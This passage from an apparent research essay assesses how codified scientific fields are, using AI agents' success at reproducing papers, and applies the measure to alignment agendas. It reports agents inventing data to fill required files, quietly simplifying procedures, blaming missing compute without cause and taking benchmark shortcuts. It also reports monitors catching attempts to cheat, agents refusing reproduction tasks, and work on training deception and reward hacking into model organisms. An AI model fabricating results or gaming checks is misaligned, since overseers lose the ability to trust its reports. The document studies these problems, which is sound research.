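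Documentation also seemed to matter. Teams starting from the final data fully reproduced 87.5 per cent of articles with a clear README, 48.3 per cent of those with an unclear one and 50.0 per cent of those with none. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the groups are small and that careful researchers may write both better instructions and better code.

A reasonable figure for this journal's reproducibility could therefore be 28, 40, 58 or 73 per cent, depending on the question being asked. Comparing psychology with another field is useful only if both start from the same materials.

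### PaperBenchX: antennas, molecules and robots

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) offers the broadest comparison of fields so far. It has 93 tasks, each based on a different paper, in 12 areas. About three-quarters of the tasks concern light or radio waves, and the rest come from computational chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. In most tasks, the agent has to use the field's own simulation software. To reproduce an antenna, for instance, the agent models it in Ansys HFSS, a commercial program, and calculates how it transmits and receives.

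The agent gets the paper, a working software environment and a description of what it must deliver. As in PaperBench, the evaluators rerun its work on a clean machine and grade the new output against a hidden rubric. The model GPT-5.6 Sol judges the requirements that need scientific interpretation. A task counts as fully reproduced if it scores above 90 per cent.

The rubric separates three stages. Modelling covers the scientific set-up and its settings, execution covers running the software properly, and validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim. These are the results for four of the ten agents, with the average for all ten:

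| Agent | Tasks fully reproduced | Mean score, per cent | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 59.1 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5 | 46.8 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 41.7 |
| HY3 (Tencent) | 2 | 27.5 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 |
| Average of all ten | 8 | 49.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 42.9 |

Fable 5.1 refused about 12 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 replaced it on those. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

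Agents could often build and run a plausible simulation that didn't give the published result. They scored at least 80 per cent on both modelling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of these passed. For example, GPT-6 Astra's simulation of a device that feeds light into an optical chip earned full marks for execution but only 41.9 per cent for validation.

When the set-up looks right but the answer is wrong, the paper may have omitted a setting that matters, or the agent may have made an ordinary mistake. The published case studies include such mistakes. In one, on a smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra recorded a critical length as a reference value but didn't use it in the model.

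Mean scores by area ranged from 34.1 per cent for radio-frequency filters to 84.3 per cent for materials science. These averages cover ten agents but only five filter papers and four materials papers. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports much lower figures for materials science. Its most successful agent, Claude Opus in Claude Code, succeeded on 53 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.4 in Codex succeeded on 23 per cent. The agents were older and a success rate isn't the same as a mean score, but materials science could rank near the top or the bottom depending on the test.

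### Why a low rate doesn't mean an unwritten field

The order of the fields by success rate changes with the version of the benchmark. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 per cent on PaperBench Code-Dev and averaged 46.8 per cent on PaperBenchX, which would suggest that machine learning is better documented than the simulation sciences. But the best score on the full version of PaperBench in April 2026 was 33.7 per cent, which would suggest the opposite.

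Two tests in physics and astronomy help to explain low scores. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, gave agents 30 physics papers whose results come from numerical calculations. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, split 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the paper. Set beside the other tests, their results look like this:

| Test | Field | What counts as success | Best result, per cent |
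|---|---|---|---|
| *Read the Paper, Write the Code* | Economics and political science | Coefficient within the original confidence interval | Over 80 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, without code | Psychology | Every number in a result matches | 41 |
| *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* | Social and behavioural sciences | Effect within 0.05 of the original | 34 |
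| Ye and colleagues | Astrophysics | Every number within the author's tolerance | 22 |
| Wu and colleagues | Twelve areas, mostly simulation | Over 90 per cent on the rubric | 14 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Physics | Over 90 per cent on each of four scores | 0 |

The third column explains the order of this table better than the idea that papers are clear in the soft sciences and obscure in the hard sciences.

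In *PRBench*, the four scores are for understanding the method, writing correct code, obtaining the right data and delivering everything requested. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, scored 78, 43, 21 and 92 per cent. The researchers give the data 60 per cent of the weight and the code 30 per cent, so the overall score is

0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 34 per cent.

The same work would score 58.5 per cent with equal weights, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's mean on PaperBenchX. It counts as zero because every score must reach 90 per cent.

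The agents scored 78 per cent for understanding but 21 per cent for data, which also suggests that details missing from the papers weren't the main problem. Qiu and colleagues accepted only papers that describe their methods in enough detail to stand alone, and physicists reproduced every result before the agents tried. The agents coded formulas incorrectly, couldn't debug their simulations and sometimes invented data to fill the required files.

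Ye and colleagues also found that agents in astrophysics sometimes substituted a simplified version of a procedure, even when the instructions spelled it out in full. Others gave up early and wrongly blamed a lack of computing power. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably more persistent, but these failures show that an agent can do badly even with a complete description.

Agents are also better at using the software of some fields than others. Machine-learning researchers mostly use a few free libraries, and agents have been trained on vast amounts of public code that uses them. Far less public code exists for a commercial antenna simulator. The knowledge of how to operate it may be thoroughly codified in manuals and training courses but missing from the paper and the agent's training data. A field can therefore score badly because its tools are unfamiliar to the agent.

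Running time matters too, as it probably did for PaperBench's reinforcement-learning papers. The time limits in PaperBenchX range from four to 72 hours, and the four agents that Wu and colleagues examined spent more than half their working time running simulations. An agent that has to wait hours for each simulation gets few chances to find a missing setting by trial and error.

Experts completed every PaperBenchX task in the same software before the agents attempted it, which is the strongest evidence against attributing the agents' failures to the papers. For the 71 tasks that all ten agents failed, the paper and the task description were apparently enough for a specialist. The experts also wrote the rubrics, so an agent may sometimes have lost marks for a different but reasonable choice. However, the rubrics are supposed to allow for alternatives, and two other experts reviewed each task.

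The experts needed a working reproduction, so they couldn't include papers whose methods they couldn't reconstruct. *PRBench* excluded papers with inadequate descriptions, and the economics and psychology tests used papers that people had already reproduced. Such rules, like those in PaperBench and CORE-Bench, remove the papers that would show that a field is badly documented.

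## Separating what the text supplies from what the agent supplies

Leaving out badly documented papers makes a field look more codified than it is. Even with a fair sample, a success rate would be hard to interpret because it depends on the agent as well as the text. The main experiments all gave an agent some account of a piece of research and checked whether it could produce the result. They differ in what the researchers changed between attempts.

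| Test | What the agent received | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Paper, authors' clarifications, web access | Model, scaffold | Papers, rubrics |
| PaperBenchX | Paper, simulation software | Model | Tasks, rubrics |
| CORE-Bench | Authors' code and data | Help with running the code, model, scaffold | Papers, questions |
| AutoExperiment | Paper, part of the authors' code | Number of missing functions, access to the paper, model | Papers, limits on steps, time and cost |
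| NanoGPT speedrun | Program for the previous record | Hints, model, scaffold | Improvements to reproduce |
| PaperRepro | Paper, related code, feedback from running its program | Which extra resources it could use | Papers, model |
| ReproBAIT | Abstract or full paper, training data | Document, model | Tools to rebuild, time, hardware |
| ReproBridge | Paper, code | Original code or repaired package, model | Tasks, pass marks, time |
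| *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* | Data, published claim, some or all of the paper | Amount of text | Studies, model |
| Wang and colleagues, astronomy | Paper, public data | Reading of three ambiguous choices | Paper, quantity to calculate |

A test that changes only the agent, like PaperBenchX, is good for ranking agents. To learn about a document, researchers have to change the document and keep the task the same. To check whether the result holds for other readers, they also have to change the agent. CORE-Bench, AutoExperiment, the speedrun, ReproBAIT and ReproBridge did both. None of the ten tests measured how much the authors' help adds, even though codified knowledge is by definition knowledge that a reader can use without that help.

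AutoExperiment also shows that how much a paper helps depends on what else the agent has. *From Reproduction to Replication* used it to compare GPT-4o agents with and without the paper they were replicating. When only one function was missing, agents without the paper often did fairly well, presumably because the surrounding code gave enough clues. The paper mattered more when more functions were missing.

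### A model with three quantities

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with a similar problem. If some students sit a hard exam and others an easy one, their marks aren't directly comparable. The theory therefore gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses the two to predict the chance of a correct answer. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies it to AI by treating agents as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

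probability of success = σ(A − D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A is the agent's ability and D is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. The agent succeeds 73 per cent of the time if A is one unit higher than D, and 95 per cent if A is three units higher.

This simple model fits agents' results quite well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted it to a large table of successes and failures. Given a random success and a random failure from that table, the model assigned the higher probability to the success about 94 per cent of the time. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted it to 250 computer-security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77 per cent for the strongest group of agents, 61 per cent for the middle group and 42 per cent for the weakest.

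Information needs a third term:

probability of success = σ(A − D − M).

D is now the difficulty of the task for someone with a complete account of the method, and M is the extra difficulty caused by missing information. M is usually larger for an abstract than for a full paper.

If an agent with an ability of 4 succeeds on 73 per cent of a field's papers, D and M must add up to 3. The work may be hard and perfectly described (D = 3, M = 0), or fairly easy and badly described (D = 1, M = 2). Testing more agents doesn't separate them, because D and M always appear as a sum. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* similarly warns that a fitted difficulty may also reflect how strict the grading is, how familiar the task is and whether it is feasible.

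The solution is to change the information and keep the task and the agent the same. The model can be rewritten in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − D − M.

Subtracting the log-odds in one information condition from those in another cancels A and D and leaves only the difference in M. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) used the same method to compare how well models answer a question in different languages without knowing how hard the question is.

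### Two invented fields

Suppose one field develops statistical methods for small datasets and another trains simulated robots. The small-data experiments take minutes and rarely go wrong (D = 0), but the papers leave out a lot (M = 1.5). The robot experiments take days and often fail (D = 3), but the papers describe nearly everything (M = 0.5).

Two agents, with abilities of 2 and 4, try to replicate papers from both fields. They work first from the paper alone and then, in fresh attempts, with authors who supply every missing detail, which reduces M to zero. With the paper alone, the weaker agent's success rate on small-data papers is σ(2 − 0 − 1.5) = σ(0.5), or 62 per cent.

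| Success, per cent | Paper alone | With authors' answers | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small data, weaker agent | 62 | 88 | 26 |
| Robots, weaker agent | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| Small data, stronger agent | 92 | 98 | 6 |
| Robots, stronger agent | 62 | 73 | 11 |

Both agents do much better on the small-data papers, although M is three times as large for those papers. Ranking the two fields by success rate would therefore make the less codified field look more codified.

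The authors' answers raise the weaker agent's success rate more on small-data papers than on robotics papers, but the reverse is true for the stronger agent. The stronger agent already succeeds on 92 per cent of the small-data papers without the answers, so its success rate there has little room to rise. Measuring the gain in log-odds corrects for this. With either agent, the answers multiply the odds of success by 4.5 for small-data papers (a log-odds gain of 1.5) and by 1.6 for robotics papers.

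Even log-odds don't help when an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. On small-data papers, an agent with an ability of 8 would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time without the authors' answers, and one with an ability of −6 would fail 99.8 per cent of the time even with them. In 100 attempts per condition, researchers would probably see no difference for either agent. Estimates become less precise well before that point. With the same number of attempts, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is about 0.37 for the weaker agent in the table and 0.84 for the stronger one. Measuring the same gap equally precisely for the stronger agent would take about five times as many attempts.

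In ReproBAIT, by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, ProteinMPNN was the only replication target where having the full paper could make a clear difference. The others were either too easy or too hard.

The model assumes that missing information hurts every agent equally, which isn't quite true. The ReproBridge package raised the log-odds by 1.4 to 1.6 for three of the agents but by only 0.8 for Claude Opus 5. Some of the difference between their percentage-point gains was therefore due to the scale, but Opus 5 also needed the package less. M depends on both the document and the agent reading it, so any estimate of M should name the agent.

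A single number may also be too simple a measure of an agent's ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence of two distinct planning abilities in language models. Reproducing research could easily require several abilities, such as writing code and managing long experiments, and the mix may differ between fields.

### Which way other factors push the result

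A small computing budget lowers the success rate, so fields whose experiments need a lot of computing look less codified than they are. It can also hide the value of better documents, because an agent that can't finish the experiment will fail even with perfect instructions. A large budget raises the success rate, because the agent can try several values for a missing setting and keep the one that works. In AutoExperiment, counting the best of five attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 35 to 48 per cent on tasks with one missing function. A fair comparison of two fields would probably set each paper's budget as a multiple of the computing the original experiment used.

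Random errors by the judge shrink the measured difference between conditions. If a judge passes a tenth of the failures and fails a tenth of the successes, a true improvement from 50 to 70 per cent is measured as 50 to 66 per cent.

Judges that overlook shortcuts push scores up. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scores with and without a shortcut and found that the shortcut raised them by 0.45 to 1.00, where full marks are typically 1. If agents take more shortcuts when the documentation is poor, overlooking those shortcuts also makes better documentation look less useful than it is. Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of the ReproBridge outcomes and found that the automated auditor had missed seven invalid outcomes from the original code but only one from the package.

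Choosing papers that people have already reproduced raises the success rate and probably hides much of the value of the authors' help. Memorisation also raises scores, perhaps most when the agent has only the abstract, and this would make the rest of the paper look less useful than it is. An unsuitable scaffold lowers scores.

### Replica and Faraday: training an agent to replicate

Developers can also train agents on replication itself, which raises their scores. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks called Replica and an agent called Faraday, which the company Inherent built and released in August 2026. Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science.

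1. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed.
2. It has an hour, internet access and a seventh of a GPU. It runs the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and draws the missing figure.
3. GPT-5.5 acts as the judge. It examines the agent's program, the record of the attempt and the original figure, then scores the attempt against a rubric. The rubric covers the figure's appearance, the support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity.

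Faraday is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the work and can delegate the programming to GPT-5.5, which Falck and colleagues believe is over a hundred times larger. In each round of training, Faraday attempted ten tasks eight times each, and the training reinforced the behaviour in the attempts that scored better than the others at the same task.

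Before this training, the combination of Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.5 scored lowest of the agents compared. Afterwards it outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73 per cent of the 242 machine-learning tasks used in its training. It beat both on 60 per cent of 68 scientific tasks that were not used in training, and its average score across all 68 was 6 per cent above Claude's and 8 per cent above GPT-5.5's. Human experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, though Falck and colleagues had chosen cases in which the judge gave it a clear lead.

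The papers were the same before and after training, so the improvement came entirely from the agent. In one chemistry task, for example, Faraday built a model that could generate new molecules, as the original did. GPT-5.5 simplified the method and could only retrieve molecules from the dataset. A field would therefore look more codified when tested with Faraday than with the untrained version. The bias is probably larger for machine learning, because all the training tasks came from that field, and this difference would distort comparisons with other fields.

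Falck and colleagues also tried to give GPT-5.5 the same skill through written instructions. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 studied GPT-5.5's attempts and the judge's feedback, then rewrote the instructions. The final version described the mistakes GPT-5.5 had been making but hardly improved its scores. Written advice can help, as PaperRepro's notes on common practice did with other models, but filling in an incomplete paper seems to depend partly on what Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall called know-how.

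Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less about these papers in training and that the newer experiments were harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, a test on famous papers will overestimate how well agents do on obscure ones.

### A study that could separate the two

No study has yet combined all the elements needed to separate the text's contribution from the agent's.

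| Element | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published after the agents' training data ends | Success without any memory of the paper | Few eligible papers, and a new set for each generation of agents |
| Several agents of different strength | How far the result depends on the reader | More attempts |
| Abstract, full paper, and paper with code | What each document adds | More attempts |
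| Authors who answer questions | What the published documents leave out | Authors' time |
| Human newcomers | Whether the results also hold for people | Days of skilled work per paper |
| A log of every choice the agent had to guess | Which details the authors should write down | People to check the log |

GPT-5.5's training data ends in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8's in January 2026, so a study of these two agents would need papers from February 2026 or later. A small field may not have enough papers that recent. Researchers could then alter older papers, as Falck and colleagues did with ten of theirs. They changed the dataset or the claim, then rewrote the text and the figure to match, so that remembering the original helped little.

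Each field needs at least one agent with a moderate success rate, so that a better document can make a visible difference. The three groups in *CWE-bench*, at 77, 61 and 42 per cent, would be suitable. Using the same agents in every field also shows whether the ranking of fields changes from one agent to another.

The agent should get the same instructions in every information condition, apart from the documents, and it shouldn't see the result it has to reproduce. For this reason, Liu and colleagues designed their research package to keep the results in a separate layer that an evaluator can withhold.

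Background material may matter as much as the paper. *ReproAgent* (2026) tested this on a PaperBench paper about adapting image generators. An agent scored 50.6 per cent with everything, 38.4 per cent without the list of requirements drawn from the paper, and 13.9 per cent without reference material. The reference material helped with tasks such as file layout and data handling. The result comes from only one paper, but it suggests that each condition should specify what the agent can consult besides the authors' own documents.

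Answers from a paper's authors can make a big difference. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 50 incomplete method descriptions. Human reviewers judged 14 per cent of the rewrites ready to implement, compared with 98 per cent when the model was also given the missing detail.

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the gap itself, its request would have resolved only 13.6 per cent of real gaps. If the authors only answer the agent's questions, the study will underestimate how much the paper leaves out. They should also read the agent's plan and correct any wrong assumptions in it.

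One check is to give the agents' documents to newcomers, people with general training in the field but no experience with the particular line of work. If the newcomers do well on papers that the agents fail, the problem is probably the agents. If the agents succeed where the newcomers fail, the agents may be supplying knowledge that a newcomer would have to get elsewhere.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' astronomy study logged every parameter they chose and where it came from. An agent can't log a guess that it doesn't notice making, so researchers should also compare the agents' programs. If one agent resizes images to 224 pixels and another to 256, the paper probably doesn't give the size, even if neither agent logged it. But if every agent uses the same wrong default, only the paper's authors are likely to spot it.

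A study would require 2,880 attempts if it covered two fields with 40 papers each and used three agents, four information conditions (including authors' answers) and three attempts per combination. At ReproBAIT's average costs of $13 to $31 per attempt, running them would cost between $37,000 and $90,000. Grading them with rubrics at PaperBench's 2025 price of $66 per attempt would add $190,000, so it would be much cheaper to choose results that a program can check. Having two newcomers attempt each of 20 papers, at 48 hours per attempt, would take 1,920 hours, or about one person's working year.

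### If an agent can infer it, why write it down?

One could object that the two contributions don't need to be separated. Authors have always left out what a competent reader can supply, and agents are becoming very competent readers. If an agent can work out the image size or find it in a few test runs, writing it down wastes the author's time. Cowan, David and Foray argued that codification depends on its costs and benefits, and better agents reduce the benefit. On this view, the success rate is what a funder needs to know. Opus 5 matched ProteinMPNN from the abstract, so the rest of the paper was no longer necessary for rebuilding that tool.

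This argument works well for many missing settings. But it holds only if whoever resumes the work has an agent at least as capable and as well informed about the subject as the one in the test. The agent may be too expensive, its developer may have withdrawn it, or it may refuse the task, as Claude Fable 5 did in ReproBAIT.

A more capable agent could even be worse at guessing old conventions. An agent trained in 2031 may fill a gap with the standard setting of 2031, although the authors used the 2026 standard. There are also facts that no agent could infer, such as which forty mislabelled scans the researchers removed.

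Liu and colleagues point out that a complete record remains usable as agents advance. If only today's best agent can fill the gaps in a record, later readers may be unable to use it. Since nobody knows which agents a successor will have, it is prudent to test an agenda's documents with the weakest one they might plausibly have to use. Where that agent fails and a stronger one succeeds, the stronger one can write down what it worked out, and the authors can check it while they are still around.

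## What the measure can say about alignment agendas

No published study seems to have compared alignment agendas by how often agents can reproduce their papers. The evidence so far comes from one or two alignment papers in a general benchmark and from tests in which agents did their own alignment research.

### Alignment papers in the existing benchmarks

PaperBench contains one paper that is clearly about alignment, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Its authors looked inside a language model to explain how direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, makes its output less toxic. A second paper, *Robust CLIP*, is about making models that read images withstand deliberately altered pictures, and counts as alignment only on a broad definition. Starace and colleagues published these scores for the two papers in 2025:

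| Score, per cent | DPO and toxicity | Its rank among the 20 papers | Robust CLIP | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, IterativeAgent | 30.3 | 7th | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 18.1 | 11th | 29.6 | 21.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 12.1 | 11th | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 3.7 | 20th | 24.7 | 16.1 |

In the same scaffold, the DPO paper ranked seventh for o1 and last for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even o1's three attempts ranged from 19.7 to 44.0 per cent. These results provide almost no evidence about whether interpretability is well codified.

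The research package that Liu and colleagues tested on PaperBench papers gives a slightly better clue. The DPO paper was one of the three on which the package helped agents most. Liu and colleagues think it helped because all three papers train models in several stages and only outline how the settings for each stage interact. However, the package drew on PaperBench's rubrics, which may have inflated the gain.

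Alignment papers are scarce in these benchmarks partly because of the selection rules. PaperBench left out theory papers and papers that depend on closed models. Salunkhe and colleagues left out papers that need paid access to a model, and papers without experiments, which made up 5 per cent of the 687 they had verified. Rules like these exclude most of agent foundations, and probably much of the work on oversight and model organisms, because researchers often do that work with commercial models.

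In the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a reader describes working on a benchmark that may be closer to safety research. It tests whether models can come up with the follow-up experiments that a paper's central claim needs. To check for memorisation, the reader asks a model to recall everything it can about a paper from its title and authors. The guesses of a model trained before the paper appeared can serve as a baseline.

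### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better at alignment research when they had a score to improve. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The measure of success is

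performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days for about $18,000.

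The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on programming. A method that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the small experiment improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point in Anthropic's production training system, within the noise. The agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

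In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to train out of small models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark they calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

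The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero. The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). These methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs.

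On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while ideas from six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents submitted more than 150.

The agents mostly converged on published methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used one such method, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Other agents had surveyed the literature before the work began, so the papers on this method may well describe it clearly enough for an agent to use and refine. But the agents may also have known the method from their own training. Agreement between runs of the same model isn't strong evidence that the papers are clear either, because *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns converge on the same strategies and the same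 failures.

These results don't show that the papers on weak-to-strong supervision are complete. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use trial and error to find a setting the papers left out. They could also ignore the papers and use any other method that raised the score. The researchers who tuned existing methods recovered only 23 per cent of the gap, so most of the agents' success must have come from something other than those methods.

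The agents succeeded because the problem was well specified. People had stated the goal, supplied the data and built a measure that mostly rewarded the right thing. They could have done the same for a problem with no useful literature, and an agenda may have excellent papers on a question that nobody knows how to score. Another version of the August report has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

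In the August experiment, each agent had to document its method in a short paper before training a model, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. The monitor rejected the method if the paper left out the training objective, how the data was constructed, or a setting needed to repeat the run. Human authors could run the same check on their papers before publication.

### Mechanistic interpretability

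Interpretability is probably the easiest of the four agendas to test. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called it "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test their findings by intervening in the network.

Suppose a paper reports that a particular feature inside a language model represents Portuguese. In a replication task, an agent would receive the paper and the model and try to find the feature. To succeed, it would have to show that the feature responds to Portuguese text but not to English text about Portugal, and that strengthening the feature makes the model write Portuguese.

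*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test much like this, except that the agent gets no paper. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features. For each of 20 concepts, the agent has to choose one of 131,072 features in Google's Gemma 2. The agent writes sample texts, checks which features respond to them and submits its best candidate. The benchmark then compares this feature with one that experts selected.

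| What the score measures | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds compared with other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from other texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How much it steers the model's writing | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent came top on each of the first three measures. For the steering score, a language model rates how relevant the generated text is to the concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The score is

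100 × (rating with the feature − higher control rating) / 4.

One control leaves the model unchanged, and the other changes its activity in a random direction. If texts average 2.5 with the feature, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the two controls, the score is 100 × (2.5 − 0.6) / 4 = 47.5. A negative result counts as zero.

The pass mark therefore matters as much here as in the other sciences. Agents would look almost as good as the experts if they only had to find a feature that recognises the concept, but the features they choose have only about half as much influence on what the model writes as the experts' features do.

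The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of the models' abilities, so the test mainly measures the agents. One could learn about the literature by giving the same agents published advice on choosing features and seeing how much they improve.

Even a perfect replication score would leave out much of what interpretability researchers know, such as which behaviours are worth explaining and when a neat explanation holds only for the examples tested. Tan's own system checks whether research followed its plan, whether rerunning it gives the same results, and whether those results generalise, but a replication score covers only the second of these.

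The other checks can find many problems. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), this system examined 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and agents. It ran the code as well as reading the reports, and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

### Scalable oversight

Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a less capable judge. In a replication task, an agent would receive the questions, the models and a paper about debate, and would have to rebuild the procedure. It would need to match both the judge's accuracy after a debate and the improvement over the same judge without one. Matching the accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent could do that by using a better judge.

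Weak-to-strong papers already have a suitable measure, the performance gap recovered. The agent would have to use the paper's method and shouldn't be able to see the score while it works.

Some debate experiments use human judges, whom an agent can't easily recruit. The agent could start from the judges' recorded decisions, but then it would reproduce only the analysis. The test would miss what the original researchers had learned about running the experiment, such as which instructions confuse judges and how much practice they need.

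A more serious limitation is that these experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor, and the researchers need to know the right answers to score the method. The agenda is meant for situations where nobody may know the right answers. An agent could reproduce every experiment without learning whether the method would still work there. Chen and colleagues describe scalable oversight as hard to supervise, unlike the ten faults they studied. Since weak-to-strong training belongs to the same agenda, a success rate for scalable oversight would cover only the part that someone has found a way to score.

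### Model organisms of misalignment

For a paper on a model organism, the agent would receive the paper and an ordinary model, and would have to train the reported fault into the model. The fault should then appear about as often as in the paper, but not in a model with harmless training. If the paper tested remedies, they should work about as well as reported.

An agent can produce the right rate of deception by training the model directly on deceptive answers, but this defeats the purpose if the paper is about how the fault arises. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. An agent that trained the model on many kinds of bad behaviour would get a similar model without reproducing that effect. The evaluators would therefore have to inspect the training data as well as the finished model.

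Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in its production training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, followed this up outside Anthropic's production system. An agent with only the original paper would also need to build its own environments. If it found no emergent misalignment, the cause might be a difference between the environments, even if the paper described everything else perfectly. Golechha and colleagues released their code and some of their trained models, which a newcomer can run.

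Some agents may also refuse to train a deceptive model, as Claude Fable 5 refused to rebuild the biology tools in ReproBAIT. Counting refusals as failures would make this agenda look less codified than it is.

A replication score can't show whether a fault that researchers deliberately trained into a model resembles one that would arise by accident. Judging this depends partly on knowing how a model behaves when it is only playing a role, which people may learn from long experience with many models.

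### Agent foundations

Many papers in agent foundations report no experiment, so an agent has no number to match. An equivalent test would be to remove the proofs from a paper and have an agent derive the theorems again. Another would be to have the agent formalise the paper, which means translating its definitions and proofs into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Success is clear in this second test because the checker either accepts a proof or rejects it.

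However, a strong agent may prove a theorem from the statement alone, and its success would then show little about the rest of the paper. Formalising the definitions would be more informative, because a proof checker doesn't accept vague ones. Several agents could formalise the same definition separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If one version counts a thermostat as an agent and another doesn't, the text has probably left a choice open, like the astronomy paper with its twelve readings. Someone would still have to ask the author which version is right, since a checker can confirm only that a proof follows from the definitions.

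Neither test captures why the author chose a definition. Suppose an author first defines an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some function. This is too broad, because even a rock maximises a function that is highest when the rock lies still. The author notices the problem and adds a condition that excludes rocks, but publishes only the final definition. A reader could formalise that definition and prove every theorem without knowing what the condition is for, and might drop the condition in the next paper to shorten the proofs.

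This is relational tacit knowledge, since the author could explain the condition in a sentence. One could test for it by asking authors which definitions they rejected and why, then asking a newcomer or an agent with only the paper what is wrong with each one.

### Reproducing a result and carrying on an agenda

Besides reproducing an agenda's results, someone who takes it over has to choose the next problem, know what others have tried without success, and judge whether a new result means anything. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested some of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, whose findings the agent couldn't have memorised or looked up, and the paper's authors graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

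One of the two questions, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and access to GPUs and the open web. It handled almost all the engineering by itself, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

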